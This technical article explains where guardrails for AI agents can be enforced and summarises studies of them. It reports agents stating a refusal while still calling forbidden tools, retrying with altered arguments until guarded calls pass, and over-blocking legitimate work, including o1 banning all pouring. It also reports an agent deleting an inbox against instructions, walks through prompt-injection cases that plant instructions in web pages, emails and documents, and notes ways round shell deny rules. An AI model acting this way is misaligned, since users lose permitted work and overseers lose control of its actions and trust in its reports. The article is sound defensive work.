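# Safety rules for AI agents: attaching them to tools, agents or workflows, and combining them

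## What is a guardrail on an AI agent, and what can it be attached to?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that read a file, query a database, send a message or run a command. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's own reasoning that can allow, change, pause or block what the agent receives, outputs or does. Guardrails are meant to catch mistakes and attacks before they do damage. For example, an agent with an email tool can write to the wrong person, and an agent that reads web pages can come across text that a stranger planted to redirect it (an attack known as prompt injection).

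People also use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into a model, tools and instructions, and puts "guidelines and guardrails" under the instructions, which are text for the model to read. Most technical documentation, including other pages of OpenAI's, keeps the word for software that runs outside the model and, unlike instructions, can stop an action.

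### The agent loop

A language model produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text.

Suppose a small firm has an AI office assistant with four tools: `read_file`, `fetch_url`, `send_email` and `run_shell`, which runs any command on the computer. An employee wants to send a report to a client called Harlow, and types "Send Harlow the March report".

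1. The firm's software sends the model this message, along with a description of the four tools.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name `read_file` and, as its argument, the location of the report.
3. The software opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. The model replies with a call to `send_email`, whose arguments are a recipient, a subject, a text and an attachment.
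5. The software sends the email and returns a confirmation. The model has nothing left to call, so it writes a closing message to the employee, and the loop ends.

An enforcement point is a place in the software that checks a rule and can stop an action. The firm can put one at each handover between the model and the software. Its code can inspect the employee's message on arrival and the full request to the model, which from step 3 onwards also contains the report. It can inspect a tool call's arguments before the tool runs, the tool's result before the model receives it, and the closing message before the employee sees it.

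Vendors divide the loop differently. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is an open format that lets a company write its checks once and use them in several agent frameworks. It has eight interception points: the five just listed, plus the model's raw reply and the start and end of a session. Microsoft supports four in Foundry, its platform for building agents. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* recommends three. It explains that if a company checks only the traffic to and from the model, nothing checks the arguments the model chooses before a tool acts on them.

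Whether a guardrail should check a tool's arguments or its result depends on the tool. For `send_email`, the arguments matter most, because the email has already been sent by the time there is a result. For `read_file`, the argument is only a file name, and checking the result can still keep the file's contents from reaching the model.

The firm does not have this choice with some tools. Anthropic runs its own web search and page-fetching tools on its own servers, and the customer's software normally gets no notice of a call until after it has run. A firm that replaced its `fetch_url` with the vendor's version would save some work, but its own code could no longer refuse an address before the page was fetched.

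Pausing is more complex to implement than blocking. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when the model calls a tool that needs approval, the software records the pending call instead of executing it and returns a saved state of the run. The application can store that state until the reviewer decides, then resume the same run with the approval or rejection.

### Tools, agents and workflows

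A tool-level rule is attached to one tool and uses that tool's name, arguments and result. For example, a rule might allow `send_email` to write only to addresses on a given list.

An agent-level rule applies to the agent as a whole. It may filter incoming requests, scan final answers, or limit the set of tools. Filters and scans have gaps once several agents work in a chain. A limit on the tool set can look a lot like a tool-level rule. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a user can deny the shell tool by its name alone, which removes it from the model's view so the model can't call it. If the user denies only commands that begin with `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files, the tool stays available and Claude Code blocks each matching call.

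A workflow-level rule applies to a sequence of steps, or to the movement of data between them, possibly across several agents. An example is "Once the assistant has read a payroll file, it may send nothing outside the firm." Microsoft gives the example of an agent that holds a key to the chat service Slack. The key is harmless for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Traditional access control checks whether the key grants access to Slack, so its result is the same before and after the agent reads the document.

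UiPath sells office automation software, and its *Guardrails* lists three levels where a guardrail can be attached: the agent, the large language model (LLM) inside it, and the tool. UiPath's *Out-of-the-box guardrails* describes a ready-made detector for personal data, which a developer can apply to the agent's input and output, every exchange with the model, the inputs and outputs of chosen tools, or any combination of these. Developers can also write their own conditions for individual tools. In UiPath's *Custom guardrails*, a condition tests a field of the tool's input or output, for example by checking whether it contains a certain word. When all the conditions hold, the software logs the event, removes selected fields, blocks the call or passes it to a person.

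Rules at UiPath's agent and LLM levels are both agent-level rules, because they apply whichever tool the agent is using. Nothing in UiPath's list covers the order of steps. Other vendors use the word "workflow", but they may not mean rules about order. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes guardrails that a developer defines at the workflow level, but these check each exchange with the model throughout the workflow. Scanning every message for credit card numbers, for example, is useful but doesn't restrict the order of steps.

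### Subject, checkpoint and author

"Level" tends to blur three separate things: what a rule is about, where software checks it, and who wrote it. UiPath's personal-data detector has one subject but up to three kinds of checkpoint. The payroll rule covers the whole task, but software can check it at a single moment, just before `send_email` runs, which is also when it would check the list of permitted addresses. The two rules differ in the information they need. Under Microsoft's specification, the program that runs the agent gives each check a "snapshot", which must include earlier tool calls, the sensitivity of data already read and any approvals. If the program leaves out this history, software can't check the payroll rule.

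Guardrails also vary in who writes them. UiPath's *ガードレール*, the Japanese and more recent edition of its guide, distinguishes guardrails that an administrator sets for all agents of a type from those that a developer sets for one agent. Claude Code takes rules from administrators, the individual user and files inside a project, so it needs an order of precedence for when they conflict. Because a project may come from a stranger, Claude Code ignores the project's own permissions until the user has marked the folder as trusted. It applies the project's prohibitions immediately, since these can only restrict the agent.

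The University of Vermont's table for Claude Code users separates what a rule covers, what checks it, and whether users can override it. Suppose an administrator wants to keep the agent out of a folder. A permission rule covers Claude Code's own file-reading tools. Claude Code checks the rule, and users cannot undo an administrator's denial. A sandbox rule for the same folder covers shell commands and any program they start. The operating system checks that rule, and users can widen access again.

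### Instructions and enforced rules

The firm could also put its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the conversation. Microsoft calls such instructions useful but says "they aren't enforceable", because they sit in the same stream of text as the user's messages, the tool results and any text an attacker has inserted. Anthropic similarly says that instructions to Claude Code shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the software allows.

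An instruction to an agent can fail without any attacker, as an accident in February 2026 showed. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, had an agent called OpenClaw going through her email. Goldman (2026) reported that it deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. In an explanation reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Yue blamed compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limits. She said that her real inbox, which was far larger than the test inbox she had used for weeks, triggered compaction, and that her instruction was lost as a result. If she is right, a check in front of the delete function would still have worked, because it would not have been part of the conversation.

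τ²-bench, a test that includes a simulated airline service desk, measures how often agents fail. The agent gets the airline's policy as a document and a set of booking tools, many of which do not enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) explains that a cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists but not whether its fare allows cancellation, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error. With OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures observed in the study were silent in this way.

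Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted violations on the same service desk. In the baseline, the only guardrail on their agent, built on an open model with 26 billion parameters, was the policy in its prompt. The agent made 353 calls that would change the airline's records, and 234 of them (66.3%) broke the policy. With a gate between the model and its tools, 3 calls out of 116 did. The baseline rate drops to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause about customer confirmation, but the gap is wide on either reading. All three authors work for the company that makes the gate.

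Reddy and colleagues measured completed tasks instead. Four gates raised the success rate of gpt-4o-mini from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment. The gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own conditions, as one would expect if the problem is rules that exist only as prose. All these models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may well break written policies less often.

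An enforced rule can still be a bad one. One of the four gates was right in all 161 of its interventions, but another was right in only 5% of the cases where it intervened. Nearly all of that second gate's refusals were false blocks, meaning that it refused actions the policy permits.

### Code and model judges

The gates in these experiments are deterministic checks: ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input. Reddy and colleagues write a gate as a function

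g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

which calls no model and changes nothing in the database. A much simpler specimen comes from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, where a sample check rejects a tool call if its text contains the characters `sk-`, the usual beginning of an OpenAI access key. The check is fast and predictable. It would also reject an email about a "risk-averse" client, and let through any password that happens to look different.

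A model judge is a language model that decides whether an action complies with a rule written in words. OpenAI's pages give the example of a customer-service agent that should not do mathematics homework. A separate model checks whether the request is homework, and a line of code uses the answer to allow or block the request. That line needs checking too, because one of the two OpenAI pages blocks the request when the answer is yes, while the first sample on the other blocks it when the answer is no, which looks like a mistake. Classifiers fall between plain code and a full judge. They are models that score a text for one kind of content, such as violence or personal data, and Microsoft's Foundry relies on them.

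LangChain, which makes a popular framework for agents, says rules in code are quick, cheap and predictable but can miss nuance, whereas models catch subtler problems but are slower and more expensive. Some evidence supports both points. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built a judge that reads the whole dialogue, reasoning that compliance often depends on what the customer said or confirmed earlier and not on any one argument in a tool call. On the airline desk, it caught more violations than guards that looked only at arguments, and blocked fewer calls. Across three commercial models, it raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts by 6 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues rebuilt this judge to measure its overhead. Simulations took 74% longer on average, and the judge needed one extra model call for every decision about a change to the records, while their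 own gate decided in microseconds.

A judge that reads the dialogue also reads anything an attacker has put there. Kang and colleagues report that their judge kept refusing correctly under three adversarial probes, which is encouraging, but three is a small number. AWS advises combining the two methods, mainly to keep delays down.

### Three rules for the office assistant

The firm has written down three rules for its assistant: staff may email clients, an email with an attachment needs a person's approval, and salary data stays inside the company. All three apply to the request to send Harlow the March report if the report contains a page on pay. The table shows the information available to a check at each level.

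| Written rule | Tool level (on `send_email`) | Agent level | Workflow level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff may email clients | The recipient's address | The employee's request; whether the assistant has an email tool at all | Where the address came from: the employee, a file or a web page |
| An email with an attachment needs a person's approval | Whether this email has an attachment | The request and the closing message | Whether someone has approved, and whether the file has changed since |
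| Salary data stays inside the company | The text and attachment of this email | Salary figures in the request or the closing message | Which files the assistant has read, and which later calls could carry their contents out |

The entries are what a check could receive if the firm's software supplies it, but even then the data may lack the fact needed to apply the rule. An address does not show whether its owner is a client, and a column of salaries may not be labelled "salary". *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies cases like these, in which an action looks proper and the user has asked for it, but it breaks a company rule because of a fact the agent cannot see. The test gives agents business data with no policy markings. Wu and Gong labelled each case as a violation or not before the runs, then read all 600 runs by hand and changed 32 of the labels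 based on what the agents had done.

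## What can a rule on a single tool enforce?

A tool-level rule decides one call at a time. It has the same form as the gates on the airline's service desk, with one more possible verdict:

f(tool name, arguments, state) → {allow, ask, deny}

where "ask" pauses the call until a person decides, and "state" covers anything the rule can look up beyond the call itself, such as a customer's record. Many systems leave the state out. For the office assistant, a rule on `send_email` that uses only the arguments could be:

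- deny, if the recipient is not on the firm's list of clients and staff;
- ask, if the recipient is on the list and the email has an attachment;
- allow, otherwise.

This rule gives the same result whatever led the model to write the email, whether an employee's request or an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page. But it can only enforce conditions that depend on the recipient, subject, text and attachment of this one email.

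The simplest rule languages compare arguments as text. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and can add a pattern in brackets. Rules that deny a call or ask for approval can also check whether a single parameter has an exact value. Rules that allow a call can't do this, because one acceptable value doesn't show that the rest of the call is safe. The comparison is literal, so a rule against starting a helper agent on the model `opus` matches only that short name. It misses calls that use the model's full identifier or leave the model unspecified, so whoever writes the rule needs to know what the calls look like in practice.

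### Trigger, check and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for rules of this kind. The firm's rule about attachments would look like this:

```
rule @inspect_attachment
trigger
  send_email
check
  has_attachment
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

1. The model requests a call to `send_email`. AgentSpec intercepts the agent's loop just before the call runs and finds every rule whose trigger names that tool.
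2. AgentSpec evaluates the check. `has_attachment` is a predicate, a short Python function that returns true or false, and the firm has to supply it. A rule can list several predicates, and it takes effect only if all of them are true. Otherwise the call goes ahead.
3. AgentSpec carries out the enforcement. Here it shows the pending email to a person. If the person approves, the software sends it, and if not, the task ends.

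The language has three other enforcements. `stop` ends the task at once, `invoke_action` runs an action the rule's author chose in advance, and `llm_self_examine` gives the model the rule it was about to break and has it plan a different step. A trigger can also be a change in the environment or the end of the task, and a predicate receives the user's request and the trajectory so far. The language can therefore express rules that aren't tied to a single tool, although the rules shown in the paper for code and robots each guard one action.

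Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. In the first, an agent that writes and runs Python received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one rule per category. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues claim over 90%. Their totals give 91% if one excludes two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw that the instruction called for. A person then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless, so the result depends on the reviewer as well as the rules.

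In the second domain, an agent controlled a robot. The rules reduced the share of dangerous instructions it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third domain was a self-driving system, tested in eight scenarios where it had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With the rules, every run complied.

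Each check took one to three milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the same test sets. The results are therefore good evidence that a rule can express and stop a known danger, but weak evidence that rules would stop dangers nobody has written down.

They also had OpenAI's o1, the strongest language model available at the time, write the rules. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too broad and others too narrow. Told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Told to protect important configuration files, it tended to protect only the ones mentioned in its examples.

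### From a policy document to checks on each tool

Most companies' rules are in a document written for staff, and someone has to turn that document into checks. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) describes how IBM's ToolGuard does this with a language model. In the paper's example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers with an economy ticket need travel insurance to cancel. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation first. These rules all apply to one tool, `cancel_reservation`.

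1. For each tool, the model lists the sentences in the document that apply to it, splits them into the smallest separate conditions and merges duplicates.
2. It judges whether software could check each condition before the call, given the arguments, the conversation and earlier tool calls. It archives the conditions that fail this test, with an explanation for a human expert.
3. It writes examples of requests that comply with each condition and requests that violate it.
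4. A model turns the examples into tests, writes one function per condition, and revises each function until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts.
5. When the agent requests a call, the guard for that tool runs all of its functions. The call goes ahead only if every function succeeds. If one fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan.

A guard can also call read-only tools, for instance to check whether a flight has three seats left before the agent books it for three passengers. ToolGuard has since become part of a product, Langflow, whose *Policies (Beta)* describes a component that generates guard code from plain-language policies and stores the code for reuse.

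Errors can enter at each stage. The best model for the first step found 77% of the sentences that human annotators had assigned to a tool, and 88% of its own assignments were right. A missed sentence produces no rule, and nothing at run time will reveal the gap. The model's combined score fell from 0.80 to as low as 0.65 when Zwerdling and colleagues padded the document with irrelevant policies, which is worrying because real company manuals are long and full of material irrelevant to any given tool. The generated code passed 82% of 61 hand-written tests when humans had assigned the sentences to tools, and 75% when the whole process was automatic.

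They then tried the automatic guards on 22 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In each task, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The guards raised the single-attempt success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the number of tasks that succeeded in all ten attempts from 5 to 11. Showing the agent the whole policy again before every action raised that number only from 5 to 6, so the gain came from enforcing the policy rather than repeating it.

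The experiment left out the benchmark's other 28 tasks, so it could not show how often the guards refuse legitimate work. Kang and colleagues included such tasks when they ran ToolGuard on the τ²-bench airline desk with models from 2025 and 2026. They measured the share of 50 tasks that succeeded in all four attempts. ToolGuard raised it from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Sonnet, the guards refused about 205 of 261 attempted changes, counting retries, and all but two of those refusals were in tasks that the agent was supposed to complete. Some of the refused calls may have been premature, but Sonnet still reliably completed only 5 of these 26 tasks, down from 13 without the guards.

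Agents also recovered poorly from refusals. Kang and colleagues measured how often an agent made a change without first doing a lookup that the policy requires, for example by cancelling a reservation without opening it. With ToolGuard, this rate rose for all three models, from 14.7% to 35.5% for Sonnet. The researchers suspect that agents reacted to the guards' fixed error messages by altering the arguments until a call got through.

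Kang and colleagues retested ToolGuard, a competitor of their own system, and report that its public code gives the guards no access to the conversation. But Zwerdling and colleagues list the conversation among the guards' inputs, and *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later paper on a rival method, also describes ToolGuard as able to use it. The retest is therefore best read as a test of guards that have access to the arguments and the database but not the conversation. Such guards are common, and the airline's policy shows why they struggle.

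### Sentences that resist the split

Kang and colleagues divided the airline's policy into 43 requirements and labelled each by the information needed to check it. The requirements fall into three groups based on these labels.

| A check needs | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the call's arguments | 14 | A booking has at most five passengers |
| A fact from the airline's records | 10 | The payment method is already in the customer's profile |
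| The conversation, sometimes with a record as well | 19 | The customer has said yes to a summary of the change |

The paper correctly stresses that a rule using only a tool call's arguments cannot enforce 29 of the 43 requirements, including every requirement about cancellation. But a guard that can query the database could also enforce many of the ten in the middle row, so ordinary code could enforce up to 24 in total. The 19 in the last row are harder to enforce.

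Some of those 19 can't be attached to a tool, because an agent can break them just by talking. For example, the airline's agents must not offer compensation unless the customer asks, and they must not give subjective recommendations. Yu and colleagues, whose gate also works on tool calls, likewise exclude rules about what an agent may say. Sentences that apply to all tools are also hard to split into rules for single tools. In Yu and colleagues' first attempt, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked the tools that do the authenticating.

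Duties are also hard to enforce with a rule on a single tool. If the policy requires the agent to cancel a flight and the agent doesn't, there is no call for a guard to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this, and *PolicyGuide* makes the same criticism of tool-level guards in general. They intervene only when the agent proposes a guarded call, and by then it may have left several earlier steps undone.

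Some sentences do concern a tool but depend on the conversation, and Kang and colleagues prove that a rule that receives only the tool call cannot always enforce them correctly. Suppose the model requests the same booking in two conversations. The customer has agreed to the price in one, but nobody has mentioned it in the other. The right decisions differ, but the rule must return the same decision for both, so at least one is wrong.

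The general version treats the guard as a forecaster. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. The guard outputs its own probability based on A alone, and its error is the squared difference between that number and the truth (1 if the call complies, 0 if it doesn't). The lowest average error it can reach is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

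The first term is uncertainty that would remain even with the full history. The second is the error added by leaving the history out, which equals the variance of p across histories that end in the same call. If half of all identical booking calls follow a clear yes and half don't, p is either 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 1/4. A guard that always outputs 50% gets this score, and more computation on the call can't improve it because the call doesn't show whether there was a clear yes.

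Their experiment fits the proof. They removed the dialogue from the input of one version of their model judge but kept the policy and the tool results. On tasks that required a change to the records, the agent's success rate had been 26%. Without the dialogue, the agent succeeded in none of 104 runs, because the judge no longer allowed any legitimate change.

The attachment rule for the office assistant is a mild example of the same problem. If the employee's manager approved the email in the chat ten minutes ago, the check on `send_email` has no access to that approval and prompts for it again, which is somewhat annoying.

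### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Because rules on single tools leave so many gaps, a firm might prefer to rely on the model's own refusals or to monitor what it writes. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether a model that refuses in words also refrains from making the tool call.

The experiment tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with mock tools in six settings, such as a pharmaceutical company and a law office. The tools returned invented records containing planted personal data. In each setting, seven scenarios asked for data the model should not fetch, most of them using known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), and two control scenarios asked for permitted data. Each scenario ran under three system prompts, which were neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use, and with enforcement software absent,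 silently logging or actively blocking. With two wordings of each request and three repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs. Forbidden calls were identified with ordinary code, and refusals in the final replies with text patterns.

Even under the safety prompt, 219 runs (about 5% of the runs under that prompt) combined a refusal in the final reply with a forbidden call, and this happened with all six models. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude under the safety prompt to 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. Newer models may well do better, but the test shows that a refusal in the chat can be a poor guide to what the agent has done.

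In one run, Claude correctly identified the jailbreak in its written reasoning. It then requested four production passwords and keys anyway, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". That run had access controls, and they blocked the requests.

Some of the 219 cases are less serious than they look. A model might query the records, realise that it should not share them, and refuse. Cartagena and Teixeira concede that their scoring can't distinguish this from worse behaviour. In four of the six settings, it counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. They reply that in a real company the query has already reached the records by the time the model refuses. This argument is stronger for `send_email`, because a model can't take back a sent email by apologising in the chat.

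Under the neutral prompt, blocking at the tool cut the rate of leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. A leak is a run in which the model made a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its reply. Blocking did not measurably reduce the number of runs with a forbidden attempt, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that enforcement catches bad calls without deterring them. Their design could hardly have detected deterrence, because the model normally gets no sign that enforcement is active until the software refuses a forbidden call, and by then the run already counts as an attempt. It remains open whether a model behaves better after it has been blocked.

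The checks also flagged 3.8% of the control runs, mostly because one model, DeepSeek V3.2, called tools more than the task needed. Cartagena developed the enforcement library used in the study. The library's rules check each call separately, so they would miss harm that comes from a sequence of permitted calls.

### Narrow tools and general ones

A check on arguments works only if the arguments have a clear meaning. `send_email` sends the email to whatever address is in its recipient field. `run_shell` has a single argument, a line of text that is itself a program. Checking whether a command sends something out of the firm would require working out from the text what the program will do.

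The AgentSpec tests roughly illustrate the difference. One rule on the robot's `pour` action prevented 96 dangerous cases by comparing the target with a list of things that may get wet. For the Python interpreter, which is about as general as a shell, Wang and colleagues needed a rule for every category of risk. Their rule for side-channel flaws, which let secrets leak through clues such as how long a program takes to run, flagged only 3 of 25 programs. The difference is in the expected direction, but the two test sets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

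Before Claude Code matches a shell command against its rules, it splits compound commands into their parts and strips common wrappers, which are small programs that run other programs. Even so, Anthropic warns that a rule to deny or ask about a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule matches the way the model usually writes the command, but the same program can run in other forms. An agent could bypass the rule even without an attacker, because it may try another way of doing the same job if its first command fails.

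A gap in an allow rule does less harm than a gap in a deny rule. In Claude Code's manual mode, if a harmless command is worded in a way that no allow rule covers, the user gets an unnecessary question. If a harmful command doesn't match a deny rule meant to block it, the remaining rules apply, and one of them may let it run. Claude Code also asks the user whenever it can't fully parse a command or the command is longer than 10,000 characters. For an agent that works unattended, though, a question can be as disruptive as a refusal.

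A rule on one tool also doesn't cover another tool with the same effect. The firm might restrict `fetch_url` to three websites, but `run_shell` could still download pages from any others. Anthropic likewise warns that limiting WebFetch, its own page-fetching tool, does not prevent network access as long as the shell is available. Claude Code partly addresses the equivalent problem for files. When a shell command redirects its output into a file, the software checks that file against the rules for its editing tool. The airline desk in τ²-bench avoids most of this problem because it has a separate tool for each kind of change and no shell, so tool-level rules may look more effective there than they would with a programmer's agent.

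Anthropic's main answer is the sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the model words it. The other answer is to give the agent narrower tools. Anthropic suggests denying the shell's usual download programs and letting the agent fetch pages through WebFetch from a list of permitted sites, adding a sandbox when the restriction must hold. The firm could go further and replace `run_shell` with tools for the few jobs that staff use it for, such as converting a document to PDF. The assistant could then no longer handle unplanned jobs, which are much of the reason for giving an agent a shell.

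A sandbox that lets the shell reach the firm's mail server can't allow email to clients while blocking email to strangers, because both go through the same server. The list of permitted recipients therefore has to stay on `send_email`, where code can read the recipient field. The agent can bypass that list unless the sandbox keeps the shell away from the mail server and every other way of sending mail.

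## What can a rule on the whole agent enforce, and where does it not run?

If the firm adds a fifth tool to its assistant, it has to write new tool-level rules for that tool, but any agent-level rules stay in place. With agent-level rules, the firm could scan every request that staff type, have a model judge compare each proposed action with a written policy, or bar any agent from having certain capabilities together. Each of these rules runs only at particular points, which depend on the software, so it may not cover everything the agent does.

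### Checks on input and output

Input checks suit rules about requests, such as refusing "Email everyone's salary to my home address", and output checks suit rules about final answers, such as removing account numbers from a reply. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, developers attach both kinds to an agent, but input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Tool checks run on the function tools that developers attach them to.

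Suppose the firm splits its assistant into three agents. A reception agent takes the request and passes the task to a research agent, which has `read_file` and `fetch_url`. The research agent then passes it to a correspondence agent, which has `send_email` and replies to the employee. Each agent has an input check for planted instructions and an output check for salary figures. A separate check on `send_email` compares the recipient with the list of clients and staff. An employee types "Look up Harlow's current email address on their website and send them the March report".

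| Step | Checks that run | Checks that do not run |
|---|---|---|
| The request reaches the reception agent | Reception's input check | |
| Reception hands the task to research | | Reception's output check, research's input check |
| Research fetches the web page and reads the report | | The firm attached none to these tools |
| Research hands the task to correspondence | | Research's output check, correspondence's input check |
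| Correspondence calls `send_email` | The recipient check | |
| Correspondence writes the closing message | Correspondence's output check | |

Four of the six agent-level checks never run. A planted instruction on the website would enter at the third step, after the only input check that runs. If the report has a page on pay, the figures leave the firm at the fifth step. The only output check that runs comes later and covers the closing message, such as "I have sent Harlow the report", which passes because it contains no figures.

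OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect. The firm would extend the check on `send_email` to the text and attachment, and add one to `fetch_url` that scans each page before the research agent receives it. But OpenAI notes that tool checks don't run on the SDK's ready-made tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files. If the firm built `run_shell` on the ready-made shell tool, a check attached to `run_shell` would never run. OpenAI recommends human approval for shell commands, and a required approval pauses the run even when the tool belongs to an agent further down the chain.

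An input check also runs alongside the agent by default, so a tool may already have run by the time the check fails.

### A judge for every proposed call

Google Cloud's *Overview* describes a different kind of agent-level rule, called semantic governance policies. These run at every tool call and use a language model as the judge. They were still in preview in November 2026.

1. The agent's model replies with a proposed tool call. Agent Gateway, which sits on the connection between the agent and its model, intercepts the reply.
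2. The gateway uses the agent's identity to look up the company's rules for that agent, and sends the judge the rules, the conversation and the proposed call.
3. The judge applies two tests. The call must match what the user asked for, and it must comply with the rules.
4. If the call passes both tests, the agent receives it and can run it. If it fails either test, the agent receives a denial with a reason instead, which it can pass on to the user.

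The company writes its rules in plain English, and the judge applies them without translating them into code. A rule can apply to all of an agent's tools or to a single one. One of Google's examples forbids automated refunds above $75. If a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, the call matches the request but breaks the rule, so the judge denies it. If a user asks for a summary of the day's calendar and the model proposes an email, the judge denies the call because it doesn't match the request, even if the company has written no rule about email.

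Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* reports an example from Google. A finance team's agent can search the shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The judge allows an email to the company's controller (its head of accounting) but, because of the rule, denies one to an outside investor with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user did not ask for it.

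The intent test catches an agent that has strayed from its task or followed a stranger's instructions, but it can't stop an employee who wants something forbidden. The written rules cover that case. The intent test also gets weaker as requests get vaguer. In Google's example of prompt injection, a user tells an agent, "Read my new emails each morning and process what you can." The agent then reads a stranger's email containing instructions to forward every message to an outside address. The judge is meant to refuse, but the user's request is so broad that the judge has to decide whether forwarding counts as processing.

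Because the judge receives the conversation, it can apply rules that a check on arguments alone can't. In an example from Google Cloud, the rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without a manager's explicit approval. The judge denies the first attempt because nothing in the conversation mentions approval. It allows the second after the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the budget. Nobody has confirmed this with the vice-president, and a user who is in a hurry or dishonest can type the same sentence without approval. If an approval matters, the firm needs to get it from the manager through a channel that the employee and the agent can't write to.

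The judge also has no access to facts outside the conversation, the rules and the agent's instructions. In the finance example, it can't determine whether the earnings release has happened unless someone has written the date into those instructions, as Google recommends. It also runs only when the model proposes a tool call, not during ordinary conversation, so it could not enforce the airline's ban on offering compensation that a customer hasn't asked for.

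Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warned in the post that Help Net Security quotes: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." The same email could therefore pass one day and fail the next. She recommends starting in dry run mode, in which the judge logs its verdicts but blocks nothing, and keeping other controls in place. Dry runs let a company find badly worded rules and frequent false blocks. They are less useful for estimating how often the judge would miss a real attack, because a trial period may not include any attacks.

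The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, where the model sends its reply piece by piece as it writes. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells customers to turn streaming off and says that leaving it on results in "no verdict or an error". An error would be visible, but with no verdict, a developer who turns on streaming to make a chat window feel faster could disable the company's policy without noticing. Administrators can also switch off the intent test, which leaves only the written rules.

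### Limits on what one agent can hold

Both kinds of check have to recognise a bad request, answer or call. A firm can avoid depending on that by never giving one agent all the capabilities an attack needs. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can plant text in something the agent reads may be able to make it fetch the private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing.

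Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check validates its actions. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as communicating, so it also covers an agent that a planted instruction could cause to delete files.

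The office assistant breaks both versions easily.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Yes | Yes, if a client or supplier wrote the file | No |
| `fetch_url` | No | Yes | Yes, because the address it requests can contain data |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes |
| `run_shell` | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a sandbox cuts off the network |

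`run_shell` has all three capabilities by itself. `read_file` and `fetch_url` have all three together, which is easy to overlook because neither looks like a tool for sending data. A planted instruction could cause the assistant to read the payroll file and then request a page on the attacker's website with the salaries in the URL.

To comply, the firm has to give something up. If it removes `fetch_url` and `run_shell`, the assistant can still send Harlow the March report, but it can't look up Harlow's address online. The firm also has to keep documents from outsiders, including invoices and CVs, out of the folders the assistant reads. If it removes `read_file` and `run_shell` instead, the assistant can research a client on the web and write to them, but it has no information about the firm's own dealings with them. If the firm removes every outside channel, the assistant can still draft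 emails, but someone else has to send them and fetch any web pages it uses.

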